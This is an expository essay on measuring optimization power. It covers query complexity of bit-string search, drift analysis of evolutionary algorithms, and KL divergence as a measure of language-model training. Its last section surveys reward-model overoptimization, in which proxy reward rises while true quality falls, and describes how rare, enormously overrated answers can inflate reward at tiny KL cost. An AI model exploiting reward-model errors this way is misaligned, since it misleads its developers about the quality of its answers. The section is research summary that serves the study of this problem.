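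A random string usually matches the target in 40 to 60 places, so its score supplies about 4.4 bits rather than 6.66. An algorithm that chooses all its queries in advance therefore needs at least 23 of them to identify the target. In 1963, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that random strings come close to this minimum. For a target of n bits, the scores of a number of random strings proportional to n/log n almost always determine the target. Later work reduced the total to about 2n/log₂ n, which is about 30 for 100 bits, ignoring smaller terms. The scores in such a search show no upward trend before the algorithm calculates the target from them and submits it as its last query.

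Simple local search works differently. It starts with a random string, flips one random bit at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score. When d bits are wrong, a flip corrects one with probability d/100, which takes 100/d queries on average. Starting with 50 wrong bits, the total is

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 450

Per Kristian Lehre and Carsten Witt proposed a broader class in 2010 that includes this method, called *unary unbiased* algorithms. "Unary" means that each new string is a mutation of one earlier string, and "unbiased" means that the algorithm treats all positions alike, and zeros and ones alike. In effect, it chooses how many bits to flip and leaves to chance which ones. Doerr, Doerr and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis*, proved that the best algorithm of this type needs

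n ln n − cn

queries, up to terms that grow more slowly than n, where c is between 0.2539 and 0.2665. For 100 bits this is roughly 435, so flipping the ideal number of bits at each step saves only about 15 queries.

An algorithm that goes through the positions from left to right needs at most 101 queries, because it never tests a position twice. An unbiased mutation cannot avoid positions that the algorithm has already tested, but an unbiased algorithm can keep track of them if it can combine two earlier strings. It starts with a random string and its opposite, which differ everywhere. At each step it picks one of the two strings and flips a bit where they differ. Half the time this is an improvement, and the two strings then agree at that position, which records that the position is settled. The search takes about two queries per bit, or about 200 in total.

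Blind sampling without repeats takes (2^100 + 1)/2 queries on average, about 6 × 10^29. The same 100-bit outcome can therefore take anywhere from a few dozen queries to more than any physical process could make.

### Values and rankings

Many search methods use the objective only to compare candidates. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (Doerr and Winzen, 2011) studies algorithms that receive the ranking of the strings they have tried but not their scores. On OneMax, the number of queries needed is still proportional to n/log n, as it is when scores are available. In a large random sample, the middle-ranked string almost certainly has half its bits right, and the algorithm can use it to reconstruct other scores.

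On BinaryValue, an algorithm that sees scores needs far fewer queries than one that sees only rankings. There is again a hidden string, but each position is worth twice the next. With four bits worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, a score of 10 can only be 8 + 2, so the first and third bits are right and the other two are wrong. One query therefore reveals the whole target, and a second submits it. With only rankings, comparing two strings shows just which one is right at the most valuable position where they differ. After t queries, such an algorithm knows at most t − 1 bits of the target.

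The table compares the two problems. The figures for 100 bits combine the general bounds with the particular methods described above.

| What the algorithm may do | OneMax, n bits | OneMax, 100 bits | BinaryValue, n bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, using scores | n/log₂ n to 2n/log₂ n | 15 to about 30 | just under 2 |
| Anything, using rankings only | proportional to n/log n | 15 to 101 | n − 1 to n + 1 |
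| Combine two strings, unbiased | at most about 2n | 15 to about 200 | at most about 2n |
| Mutate one string, unbiased | n ln n − cn | about 435 | proportional to n log n |
| Ignore all feedback | (2^n + 1)/2 | 6 × 10^29 | (2^n + 1)/2 |

BinaryValue is easier than OneMax when the search process gets scores, but OneMax is easier when it gets only rankings and the strings are long enough. Since even the order of difficulty can depend on the kind of feedback, a searcher's power can't simply be the difficulty of the hardest problem it solves.

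It also matters whether we count queries or rounds. Natural selection tests a whole generation at once, which uses many queries but little time. For unary unbiased algorithms that test λ strings per round, Doerr states that the number of queries on OneMax is proportional to λn/log λ + n log n. When λ is large, the number of rounds is therefore roughly proportional to n/log λ. Increasing λ from a thousand to a million roughly halves the rounds but multiplies the queries by about 500.

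### Flat landscapes, needles and traps

The best algorithm for a class may be very different from the ones people use. In an extreme version of a test problem called Jump, a string of 100 bits scores 100 if every bit is right, 50 if exactly half are right, and 0 otherwise. Every string except the correct one scores 0 or 50, so local search has no gradual improvement to follow, and standard methods take exponentially long. Yet for strings of n bits, the black-box complexity is only n plus a term proportional to √n.

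One method that achieves this draws random strings until one scores 50, which takes about 12 tries. It then flips the first bit together with each of the other bits in turn. The score stays at 50 only if one of the two bits was right and the other wrong. After 99 such tests, the algorithm has sorted the bits into two groups, one entirely right and the other entirely wrong. It flips one group, and if that fails, it flips the other instead. The whole process takes about 113 queries.

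No such trick works on needle problems like the silent lock, where no algorithm does better than trying candidates at random without repeats. For a 100-bit needle, the ideal black-box algorithm and the most naive one both need about 6 × 10^29 queries.

A trap is a problem whose scores lead away from the optimum. *The program is still there* (2026), a paper on searching for computer programs, cites a result of Droste, Jansen and Wegener that every black-box algorithm needs as many queries on a trap with a hidden optimum as on a needle-in-a-haystack problem. The best algorithm does no worse with misleading scores than with useless ones, because it can ignore them. A hill climber follows the scores away from the optimum and may never reach it.

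### Why a single problem has complexity one

If a class contains only one objective, its unrestricted black-box complexity is one, whether the objective is to open a three-dial lock or to design a jet engine. The definition takes the minimum over all algorithms, and some algorithm has the optimum written into it and submits it as its first query.

More generally, a class of m objectives has a complexity of at most (m + 1)/2, because an algorithm can store one optimum for each objective and try them in random order. This bound does not depend on the size of the search space. If the target is one of ten known strings, 5.5 queries are enough on average, even when the strings are 100 bits long.

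Success on one problem is therefore weak evidence of search ability. A thief who opens a lock on the first try may be a skilled safecracker or may have read the combination on a note. To find out which, we would have to decide which other locks count and watch the thief try them. The same difficulty applies to claims about natural selection, which produced the eye and the immune system under particular conditions on one planet. The minimum number of queries needed to produce either is one, unless we specify a class of other problems that evolution might have faced instead.

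Restricting the algorithms avoids this result. A unary unbiased algorithm can't write down a string that its designer knows, and has to reach it through random mutations. Such an algorithm needs at least on the order of n log n queries for any single objective with a unique optimum. For a target of three ones, *Maximizing Drift is Not Optimal for Solving OneMax* (Buskulic and Doerr, 2019) calculates that the best local search that uses its current score to choose how many bits to flip needs 3.375 queries on average. This number measures how hard it is to build the string using the permitted moves, even when the designer knows the answer.

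### Queries without computation

Counting only queries makes sense when testing candidates takes most of the effort. This measure suits natural selection, which does no calculation between tests. It is less suitable for an engineer, who may spend a year on calculations before building one prototype.

Black-box complexity puts no limit on the calculation between queries. The MaxClique problem is to find the largest group of nodes in a network that are all connected to one another. It is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP. But a black-box algorithm can reconstruct the whole network by querying each pair of nodes, which takes n(n − 1)/2 queries. It can then calculate the largest group without further queries and submit it as one final query. For 100 nodes this takes at most 4,951 queries. The calculation might take longer than the age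 of the universe, but the query count doesn't include it.

Restricting how the algorithm generates candidates doesn't solve the problem. Splitting a set of whole numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible is also NP-hard, yet when the numbers are all different, a unary unbiased algorithm can do it in a number of queries proportional to n log n. It learns the numbers, calculates the best split without further queries, and then uses random mutations to move the numbers into the right groups.

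Droste, Jansen and Wegener suggested allowing only polynomial time between queries. Doerr decided against this in the survey because it would mix two measures of complexity. The issue still comes up. Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, had AI agents invent black-box algorithms and use the proof language Lean to prove limits on the algorithms' expected number of queries. Twelve of fifteen runs produced a machine-checked limit, but only nine had a polynomial limit that did not rely on free computation between queries.

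Counting queries also fails to separate the 60-bit subtraction and satisfiability puzzles, which tie on Yudkowsky's measure. A solver who can read the puzzle faces a single known objective, so the complexity is one query in both cases. If the puzzle is hidden and each query returns only "right" or "wrong", both are needle-in-a-haystack problems that take about 5.8 × 10^17 queries. The puzzles differ in how much work it takes to get from the written puzzle to the answer.

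One measure that charges for this work comes from a search method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. If a program of L bits finds the answer in W steps, the method gets there in roughly 2^L × W steps. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) uses the logarithm of this quantity,

L + log₂ W

minimized over programs that solve the task. Subtracting 60-bit numbers takes around 60 steps, which adds about 6 bits to the length of the program. Trying every assignment in the satisfiability puzzle takes up to 2^60 steps and adds up to 60 bits. This separates the two puzzles, but program length depends on the reference machine, as it did for Legg and Hutter's measure. It also rates the difficulty of tasks, so it would still need some way of combining tasks to rate a searcher.

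### Blind cost divided by observed cost

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a single number for comparing search processes as different as cells and brains. They call it search efficiency and treat it as a measure of biological intelligence:

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of blind search / expected cost of the organism's search)

The blind search is a random walk that faces the same constraints and costs as the organism. A K of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means a further tenfold reduction in cost relative to the blind search. The formula resembles active information, with costs in place of probabilities of success.

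Their first example is an amoeba that follows a chemical signal for 100 micrometers, about ten times its own length, in about 100 seconds. From measurements of undirected movement, they estimate that random wandering would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. This gives a K of about 2.2. They note that another common formula for random walks would halve the random wandering time, which would lower K by 0.3.

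Chis-Ciure and Levin's second example is a flatworm that loses its head in a solution of barium chloride and grows a new, barium-tolerant one by day 37. About 2,700 of its gene transcripts change activity. They suppose that tolerance requires a coordinated change in ten of these transcripts, and there are 5.6 × 10^27 possible sets of ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one set every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds. The worm took 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

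They call this estimate very conservative, but it depends heavily on the assumption of ten genes. By the same calculation, K would be 0.1 for two genes, 8.6 for five and 43.7 for twenty. The estimate also assumes that only one set of genes works. If a million sets worked, K would be about six points lower.

The paper also claims that K automatically corrects for the difficulty of the task, because blind search and the search being measured both take longer on bigger problems. OneMax is a counterexample. For 100 bits, blind search takes about 2^100 queries and the best unary unbiased algorithm about 435, so K is 27.5. For 200 bits, the same kind of algorithm needs about 1,010 queries, and K rises to 57.2. Doubling the length of the string adds almost 30 points without any improvement in the method, while cutting the 435 queries to the theoretical minimum of 15 would add only 1.5. K would also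 rise by one point if the amoeba traveled ten times as far at the same speed, because its own time would increase tenfold and the blind time a hundredfold.

K also fully counts knowledge the searcher already had. A blind thief who may repeat settings needs 1,000 tries on average to open the three-dial lock. A thief who tries the settings in order has a K of 0.3, and the one with the stethoscope has at least 1.5. A thief who already knows the combination does no searching but has a K of 3, the highest possible.

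Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model" and see it as an advantage that people must state their assumptions to use the formula. For two searchers on the same problem, the assumptions about blind search don't matter, because the blind-search time cancels when we subtract one K from the other, leaving only the ratio of the times the searchers actually took. The amoeba and the flatworm face different problems, so their blind-search times differ and don't cancel. The flatworm took 32,000 times as long as the amoeba, but its K is 19 points higher because blind search would take more than 10^23 times as long on its problem as on the amoeba's.

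## Measuring progress per step: drift analysis

Dovetail defines optimization power as a rate, like power in physics. If it is a rate, it should be possible to measure how fast a search is progressing at each step. Bits of improbability and query counts describe a whole search, so neither gives a rate directly. Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms, which search by random mutation and selection, calculate a rate of progress called *drift*.

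### Distance and drift

A rate of progress requires a measure of how far the search still has to go. The analyst chooses a *distance function*, which gives every state of the search a number that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If X is the current distance, the drift at distance s is

drift(s) = average decrease in X over the next step, given that X = s

On OneMax, an obvious distance is the number of wrong bits. If X of 100 bits are wrong, local search corrects one with probability X/100 at each step, so the drift is X/100. The drift is 0.5 corrections per step when 50 bits are wrong and 0.01 when one is wrong.

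The search does not use the distance function. Lengler (2018) writes in *Drift Analysis* that finding a suitable one is often the key insight in an analysis, and that there is no recipe for it.

### From drift to running time

Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, introduces the main theorem with a lottery winner who has a million dollars and spends an average of $10,000 a day. The money lasts 100 days on average. This is true even if the winner sometimes gains money at a casino, or gambles more on the day after a big win. In general, if the drift is at least δ until the search reaches its goal, the *additive drift theorem* states that

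expected time ≤ starting distance / δ

The proof adds up the progress from each step. Every step before the goal reduces the expected distance by at least δ, so a search that takes T steps on average reduces it by at least δ × T in total. This total can't exceed the starting distance, because the distance never falls below zero.

That last condition is necessary. Kötzing describes a process that starts at 1 and at each step either stays there or, with probability 1/n, jumps to −n + 1. Its average progress is 1 per step, but it takes n steps on average to reach zero or below.

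If the drift is exactly δ at every step and the distance has an upper limit, the expected time is exactly the starting distance divided by δ. Whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones doesn't affect this average, but it can greatly affect how long a typical run takes. In one of Lengler's examples, a gambler starts with $1, bets $1 at a time, and loses each bet with probability 1/2 + 1/n. The average time to ruin is n/2 games. If n is a million, the average is 500,000 games, but at least 70% of such gamblers are broke within 27 games.

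For local search on 100 bits, the additive theorem gives a poor estimate because it uses the slowest drift for the whole run. The drift falls to 1/100 when one wrong bit is left, so the bound starting from 50 wrong bits is 50 ÷ 1/100 = 5,000 steps.

Doerr, Johannsen and Winzen (2011), in *Multiplicative Drift Analysis*, deal with searches that slow down as they approach the goal. Suppose the drift at distance s is at least δ × s, and the smallest distance above zero is 1. Then

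expected time ≤ (1 + ln(starting distance)) / δ

The proof replaces the distance X with 1 + ln X, except at the goal, where the value stays zero. Losing 1% of the distance lowers the logarithm by about 0.01, whether the distance is 100 or 10. The drift on the new scale is therefore at least δ everywhere, so the additive theorem applies.

Local search corrects an average of 1% of the remaining wrong bits per step, so δ is 1/100. Even if all 100 bits are wrong at the start, the average number of steps needed is at most 100 × (1 + ln 100), or about 560. If 50 bits are wrong at the start, the bound is 491 and the exact average is 450. A companion result shows that the chance of needing more than about 860 steps is below 2%.

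### The same run in bits per step

Yudkowsky's measure provides another scale for the same run. With a uniform baseline, a string with 50 wrong bits scores 0.9 bits and the target scores 100. Multiplying the bits gained from the next correction by the chance of making it gives a rate in bits per step:

| Wrong bits left | Chance of a correction | Bits gained by it | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
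| 50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 1.64 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 3.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 6.66 | 0.07 |

Corrections near the target gain more bits of optimization because few strings are better, but local search takes longer to find them. The expected gain per step peaks at about 0.41 bits when 23 of the string's bits are wrong, then falls to a sixth of that by the last correction.

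The two scales show fast progress at different stages of the search. Measured in wrong bits, progress is fastest at the beginning. If all 100 bits are wrong, the first step is certain to correct one, but it gains almost nothing in Yudkowsky's bits, because almost every random string is at least as good as the result.

Dividing the total gain by the total time gives an average of 0.22 bits per step, but this average also depends on the length of the string. It drops to 0.15 bits per step for a 1,000-bit string, calculated with the running-time formula that Doerr and colleagues cite in their 2018 study of OneMax.

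### Different distances for one search

BinaryValue, in which each position is worth twice the next, shows how much measured progress depends on the choice of distance. Local search flips only one bit at a time, so on both BinaryValue and OneMax it keeps exactly the flips that correct a bit. Given the same random choices, it visits the same strings on both problems.

Lengler analyzes this run with two distance functions. The first is the number of wrong bits, which gives the bound of 560 steps for 100 bits. The second is the shortfall in score, which also shrinks by an average of 1% per step but can start as high as 2^100 − 1, so the bound is about 7,000 steps. This second bound is too high because one correction can take the shortfall from a huge number to zero, and the logarithm in the theorem underestimates the progress from such jumps.

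Using the expected number of remaining steps as the distance function always makes the drift constant. For local search on 100 bits, this distance is 450 when 50 bits are wrong, 382 when 25 are wrong, and 100 when one is wrong. By this measure, a search that has corrected half of its 50 wrong bits still has 85% of the distance left.

Under this distance the drift is exactly 1, because on average each step leaves one step fewer to take. This holds for any search with a finite expected running time, on any problem, so a hill climber and a blind search would both progress at a rate of 1 and differ only in their starting distances. To use this distance, the analyst also has to know the running time already, as Doerr, Johannsen and Winzen point out, though a guess at the running time often suggests a good distance function.

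### When drift points away from the goal

A walker who steps toward a goal with probability 40% and away from it with probability 60% has a (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, chance of ever getting ten steps closer. For 100 steps, the chance is about 2 in 10^18. The *negative drift theorem* extends this to search processes. If, over some range of distances, each step moves the search away from the goal by at least a constant amount on average, and large jumps are exponentially rare, the time needed to cross that range grows exponentially with its width.

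A small change of setting can put a search in this position. *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi, 2026) studies the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one string. At each step, the algorithm flips each of the string's n bits independently with probability χ/n, so it flips χ bits on average, and it keeps the new string if it scores at least as well. The paper's main problem is a version of BinaryValue in which the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on are randomly reassigned to the bits at every step. The correct string always has the highest score, and correcting one bit alone always raises the score.

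Steps that flip several bits cause the difficulty. Near the target, a flip of k bits rarely includes more than one wrong bit. If it includes one, the algorithm keeps the new string only if that bit happens to have the largest weight of the k, which has probability 1/k. In that case it has corrected one bit and spoiled k − 1 others. Averaged over k, the drift when a small fraction α of the bits is wrong comes to about

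α × (2 − χ − 2e^(−χ))

The expression in brackets is 0.05 for χ = 1.5 and −0.07 for χ = 1.7, and it changes sign at about χ = 1.594. Hasebe and colleagues prove that below this threshold the expected time is at most proportional to n log n, and above it the time is exponential in n. Raising the average number of flips per step from 1.5 to 1.7 is enough to cross the threshold.

Above the threshold, the search makes good progress at first but soon stalls at a certain proportion of correct bits, because the drift is positive far from the target and negative close to it. Early progress alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the search will finish. For long strings, the formula of Hasebe and colleagues gives a stalling point of about 96% correct for χ = 1.7 and 73% for χ = 3. The second figure fits earlier experiments, in which a search with χ = 3 was still below 80% after 1,000n steps.

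The threshold also depends on the problem. If the weights are redrawn at random between 0 and 1 at each step, the threshold rises to about 2.765. An algorithm with χ = 2 is therefore fast on this problem but exponentially slow on the previous one. On ordinary BinaryValue, where the weights stay fixed, no constant value of χ makes the running time exponential.

### A reversal on rugged OneMax

On plain OneMax with 100 bits, local search needs about 450 steps and random search about 10^30. *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2022) shows that noise can reverse this order. In its experiments, a string's score is its number of correct bits plus a random bonus or penalty with a variance of 5. Each string's bonus or penalty never changes, so testing the string again provides no new information. Each search ran for n² steps on strings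 of n bits, with n from 100 to 1,000, and the results were averaged over 100 runs.

Local search and the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm started with 50% of the bits correct and never got above 60%. For 1,000 bits, they had a million steps, about 150 times as many as local search needs without noise. Random search did better than both, and local search did worst.

The compact genetic algorithm found the fully correct string every time. It stores a probability for each position, starting at 1/2, instead of a current string. At each step it draws two strings from these probabilities and compares their scores. At each position where the strings differ, it shifts the probability slightly toward the better string's value.

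Local search fails because it favors strings with large random bonuses. Each new string has to beat the last one, so the bonuses of the accepted strings grow faster than their number of correct bits. Soon the current string's bonus is so large that none of its neighbors can match it. The compact genetic algorithm almost never draws the same string twice before it is close to the target, so the bonuses act like fresh noise at each comparison and average out over many small shifts.

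In this setting, the number of wrong bits no longer determines the drift. Local search makes an average of 0.12 corrections per step from a fresh random string with 50 of 100 bits wrong, but none from a string with 50 wrong bits and an exceptionally large bonus. The compact genetic algorithm has no current string, so Friedrich and colleagues had to measure its progress by the sum of the stored probabilities instead.

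Their ranking counts correct bits, but the searches use only the noisy score. The string with the highest noisy score probably has some wrong bits. The result therefore matters most to someone who cares about the underlying quality but has to search with a flawed measure of it.

### Taking the largest expected step

Fast immediate progress is an almost ideal guide on plain OneMax, despite its failure on rugged OneMax. Doerr and colleagues studied an algorithm that always mutates its best string by flipping whichever number of bits gives the largest expected gain. Its running time exceeds that of the best unary unbiased algorithm by at most a term that becomes negligible as n grows.

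The best number of bits to flip depends on how many are wrong. With 50 of 100 wrong, flipping one bit has a drift of 0.5, flipping three has a drift of 0.74, and flipping more does better still. Once only about a third are wrong, flipping one bit is best. Local search always flips one bit, but it spends only about 38 of its 450 steps before that point, so flipping more bits early on would save little time.

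The advantage looks larger if both algorithms stop early. After the same number of steps, the drift maximizer's string has about 13% fewer wrong bits. This is the same 14-step lead, since the expected number of wrong bits shrinks by 1% per step.

Maximizing drift isn't exactly optimal. In a three-bit string with two wrong bits, flipping one random bit corrects one with probability 2/3, and flipping two random bits corrects both with probability 1/3. Both moves have a drift of 2/3, but flipping pairs finishes in 3 steps on average, while flipping single bits takes 4.5 because the search still has to find the last wrong bit. Drift measured in wrong bits doesn't account for the time saved by skipping that slow final stage.

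OneMax is also the most favorable case for this strategy, since the score always gives the exact distance to the target. The strategy fails on trap problems, and on some others following the score leads to the optimum by a route too long for any search to finish.

### Targets, starting points and automated proofs

Many searches stop before they reach the optimum, so theorists also calculate the time to reach a chosen quality. In *Anytime Analysis on BinVal*, Kötzing and Sander (2026) calculate the time to get the k most valuable bits of BinaryValue right. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm with χ = 1 takes time proportional to n log k. It needs millions of steps to get the first ten bits of a million right, because it flips each bit only about once in a million steps. For a version that adjusts its mutation rate after each success or failure, the number of steps grows only slightly faster than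 k, however long the string is. These results cover targets that are a small fraction of the string, and they don't imply a similar advantage in getting the whole string right.

*A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Doerr and Neumann, 2021) reports that some evolutionary algorithms benefit much more than others from starting with a good solution. The best settings also depend on the starting point, so a ranking of settings from random starts may not hold for a search that begins near the goal.

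Until recently, specialists had to work out each of these rates by hand. Lehre has automated much of this work, using a version of the additive drift theorem proved in Lean. For each algorithm his AI agents design, they choose a distance function and prove that each step has at least some probability p of reducing the distance by ε or more, with strict limits on setbacks. The expected time is then at most 4/(εp). The agents designed an algorithm for a problem called CycleUncover and compared it with the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm without running either. Their algorithm needs at most on the order of n² queries, while the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many.

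This provides rates for many more searches, but not on a common scale. Each proof uses a distance function designed for its algorithm and problem, so a drift of 0.01 in one proof may represent faster progress than a drift of 0.1 in another. A drift describes one process on one problem, in one state and under one distance function. To compare two searches, we have to convert their drifts into the expected time to reach the same target, which is again a number of queries.

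## KL divergence as a measure of optimization in language models

Competing methods for training a language model often share a starting point and an objective, whereas evolution and engineers do not. Language model researchers routinely express the amount of optimization as a single number, the KL divergence from the starting model, and they have tested how well it predicts results.

### Reward models and distance from the start

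A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers want to shift probability toward the answers people prefer, but paying people to judge every answer would cost too much, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would choose. The score this model gives an answer is called the *proxy reward*.

Here the starting model's distribution p is the baseline, and the proxy reward is the objective. If optimization produces a new distribution p′, the KL divergence D(p′‖p) is the average of ln [p′(x) / p(x)] over the new model's answers x. The natural logarithm gives the result in *nats* (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose the starting model begins one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every answer that way without changing how those answers continue. The divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (10 bits).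 The formula doesn't include the reward, so the divergence is the same whether this change raises or lowers the reward.

Developers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward during training. This *KL penalty* keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### The best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. To find its KL divergence, replace each answer's reward with u, the share of the starting model's answers that it beats. If there are no ties and each particular answer is very improbable, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest of n draws is below u with probability u^n, so its probability density is n × u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

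KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the largest of n draws.

Yudkowsky's measure gives the chosen answer a score of −log₂(1 − u). Its average is the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n in nats, which is slightly higher than the KL divergence:

| n | KL divergence, bits | Average of Yudkowsky's measure, bits |
|---|---|---|
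| 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 14.1 |

The difference starts at 1.44 bits, the score a single random draw gets by luck, and approaches 2.28 bits as the number of draws grows. For large n, doubling the number of draws adds about one bit to both measures. Neither measure depends on the quality of the reward model. Choosing the alphabetically last of 1,000 answers also gives 8.5 and 10.8 bits when alphabetical order is the objective.

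*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but the formula gives 2 bits for n = 10 and keeps growing with n. The formula also overstates the divergence for the three-dial lock. A thief who tries 1,000 random settings, possibly with repeats, opens the lock 63% of the time. The actual divergence is 5.4 bits, but the formula gives 8.5.

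The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error for n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. Answers of a paragraph or more usually meet this condition, but one-word answers don't.

### The 2022 overoptimization experiment

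Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as the proxy reward rises. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the *gold* reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

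They then optimized answers against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly generates answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a pattern they called overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

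best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. In most cases they change smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and larger proxies allow a higher peak in the gold reward. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward would peak at 6.25 nats, when n is about 1,400. It would return to its starting level at 25 nats, when n is about 200 billion.

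Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. KL was also a consistent guide to gold reward within reinforcement learning. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't change the gold reward at a given divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence.

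Individual results varied a lot around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy model chose "A sponge" from ten answers, with a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 answers it chose one about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000 it chose a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. The gold model also only approximates human judgment, and the experiment couldn't detect errors that came from this.

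### Equal KL with unequal results

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold reward, and it also reached a far higher KL before the gold reward began to fall. KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. It grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is not suitable for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. A model can change in ways that don't affect the reward, as in the "Certainly" example, which produces as much KL as choosing the best of about 2,700 answers. A small but well-aimed change can also have a large effect.

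The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but later reached a higher peak gold reward. Proxy reward has arbitrary units. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that the gap between proxy and true reward changes with those units, so the gap can't be compared across unrelated tests without calibration.

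Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much reward any method could gain for a given KL. The best distribution is that of a Boltzmann optimizer with weights e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The logarithm of new over old probability is therefore r/λ minus a constant. Averaging this logarithm over the new distribution gives D(p′‖p), and averaging it over the old one gives −D(p‖p′). Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant, so

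gain in average reward = λ × [D(p′‖p) + D(p‖p′)]

If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the maximum gain in average reward is σ√(2 × KL). Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the original model, so its maximum gain is 3.44σ. Its actual gain averages 3.24σ, or 94% of the maximum.

Their experiments on summarization and safety training gave a similar result. Best-of-n was close to the limit at every KL they tested, while three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) were well below it, even with the best settings from an extensive search. Comparing each method with the limit puts the inefficiency that Gao and colleagues found on a common scale. Best-of-n still takes a lot of compute, as it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt to get near the limit at the highest KL.

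### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The square-root rule depends on very high rewards being extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, there are new distributions with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

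Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Answers with rewards above a million have a probability of 10^−18. If the model instead produces them once in 10,000 answers, its average reward rises by about 150, but its KL divergence from the original distribution is only 0.003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a change with the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08.

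A language model can be changed so that about one answer in 10,000 receives an enormous reward while the other 9,999 stay as good as they were before. If the enormous rewards are mistakes by the reward model, the average true quality barely changes, although the average proxy reward rises greatly. A KL penalty gives little protection because it weights the change by how often the model produces such an answer, which is rarely.

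Accepting only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, the average quality of accepted answers eventually returns to its level without selection as the threshold rises. If the error has sufficiently light tails and true quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

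Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also used a search algorithm to find strings of text that one of the models scored unusually highly. The starting model was so unlikely to write the highest-scoring string that a model giving it as 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the starting model. This change would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

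The theorem probably doesn't explain the 2022 curves. Light-tailed, independent errors would not make the gold reward fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are related to quality, and that the answers the reward model overrates most tend to be worse. The theorem also shows only that a harmful distribution exists, and training might not find it. But KL can't be a general measure of optimization if the objective can rise almost without limit while KL stays close to zero.

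### Newer overoptimization curves

Later experiments showed the same rise and fall with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a case where the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On difficult medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 the gold score had fallen, while the proxy had reached 72%.

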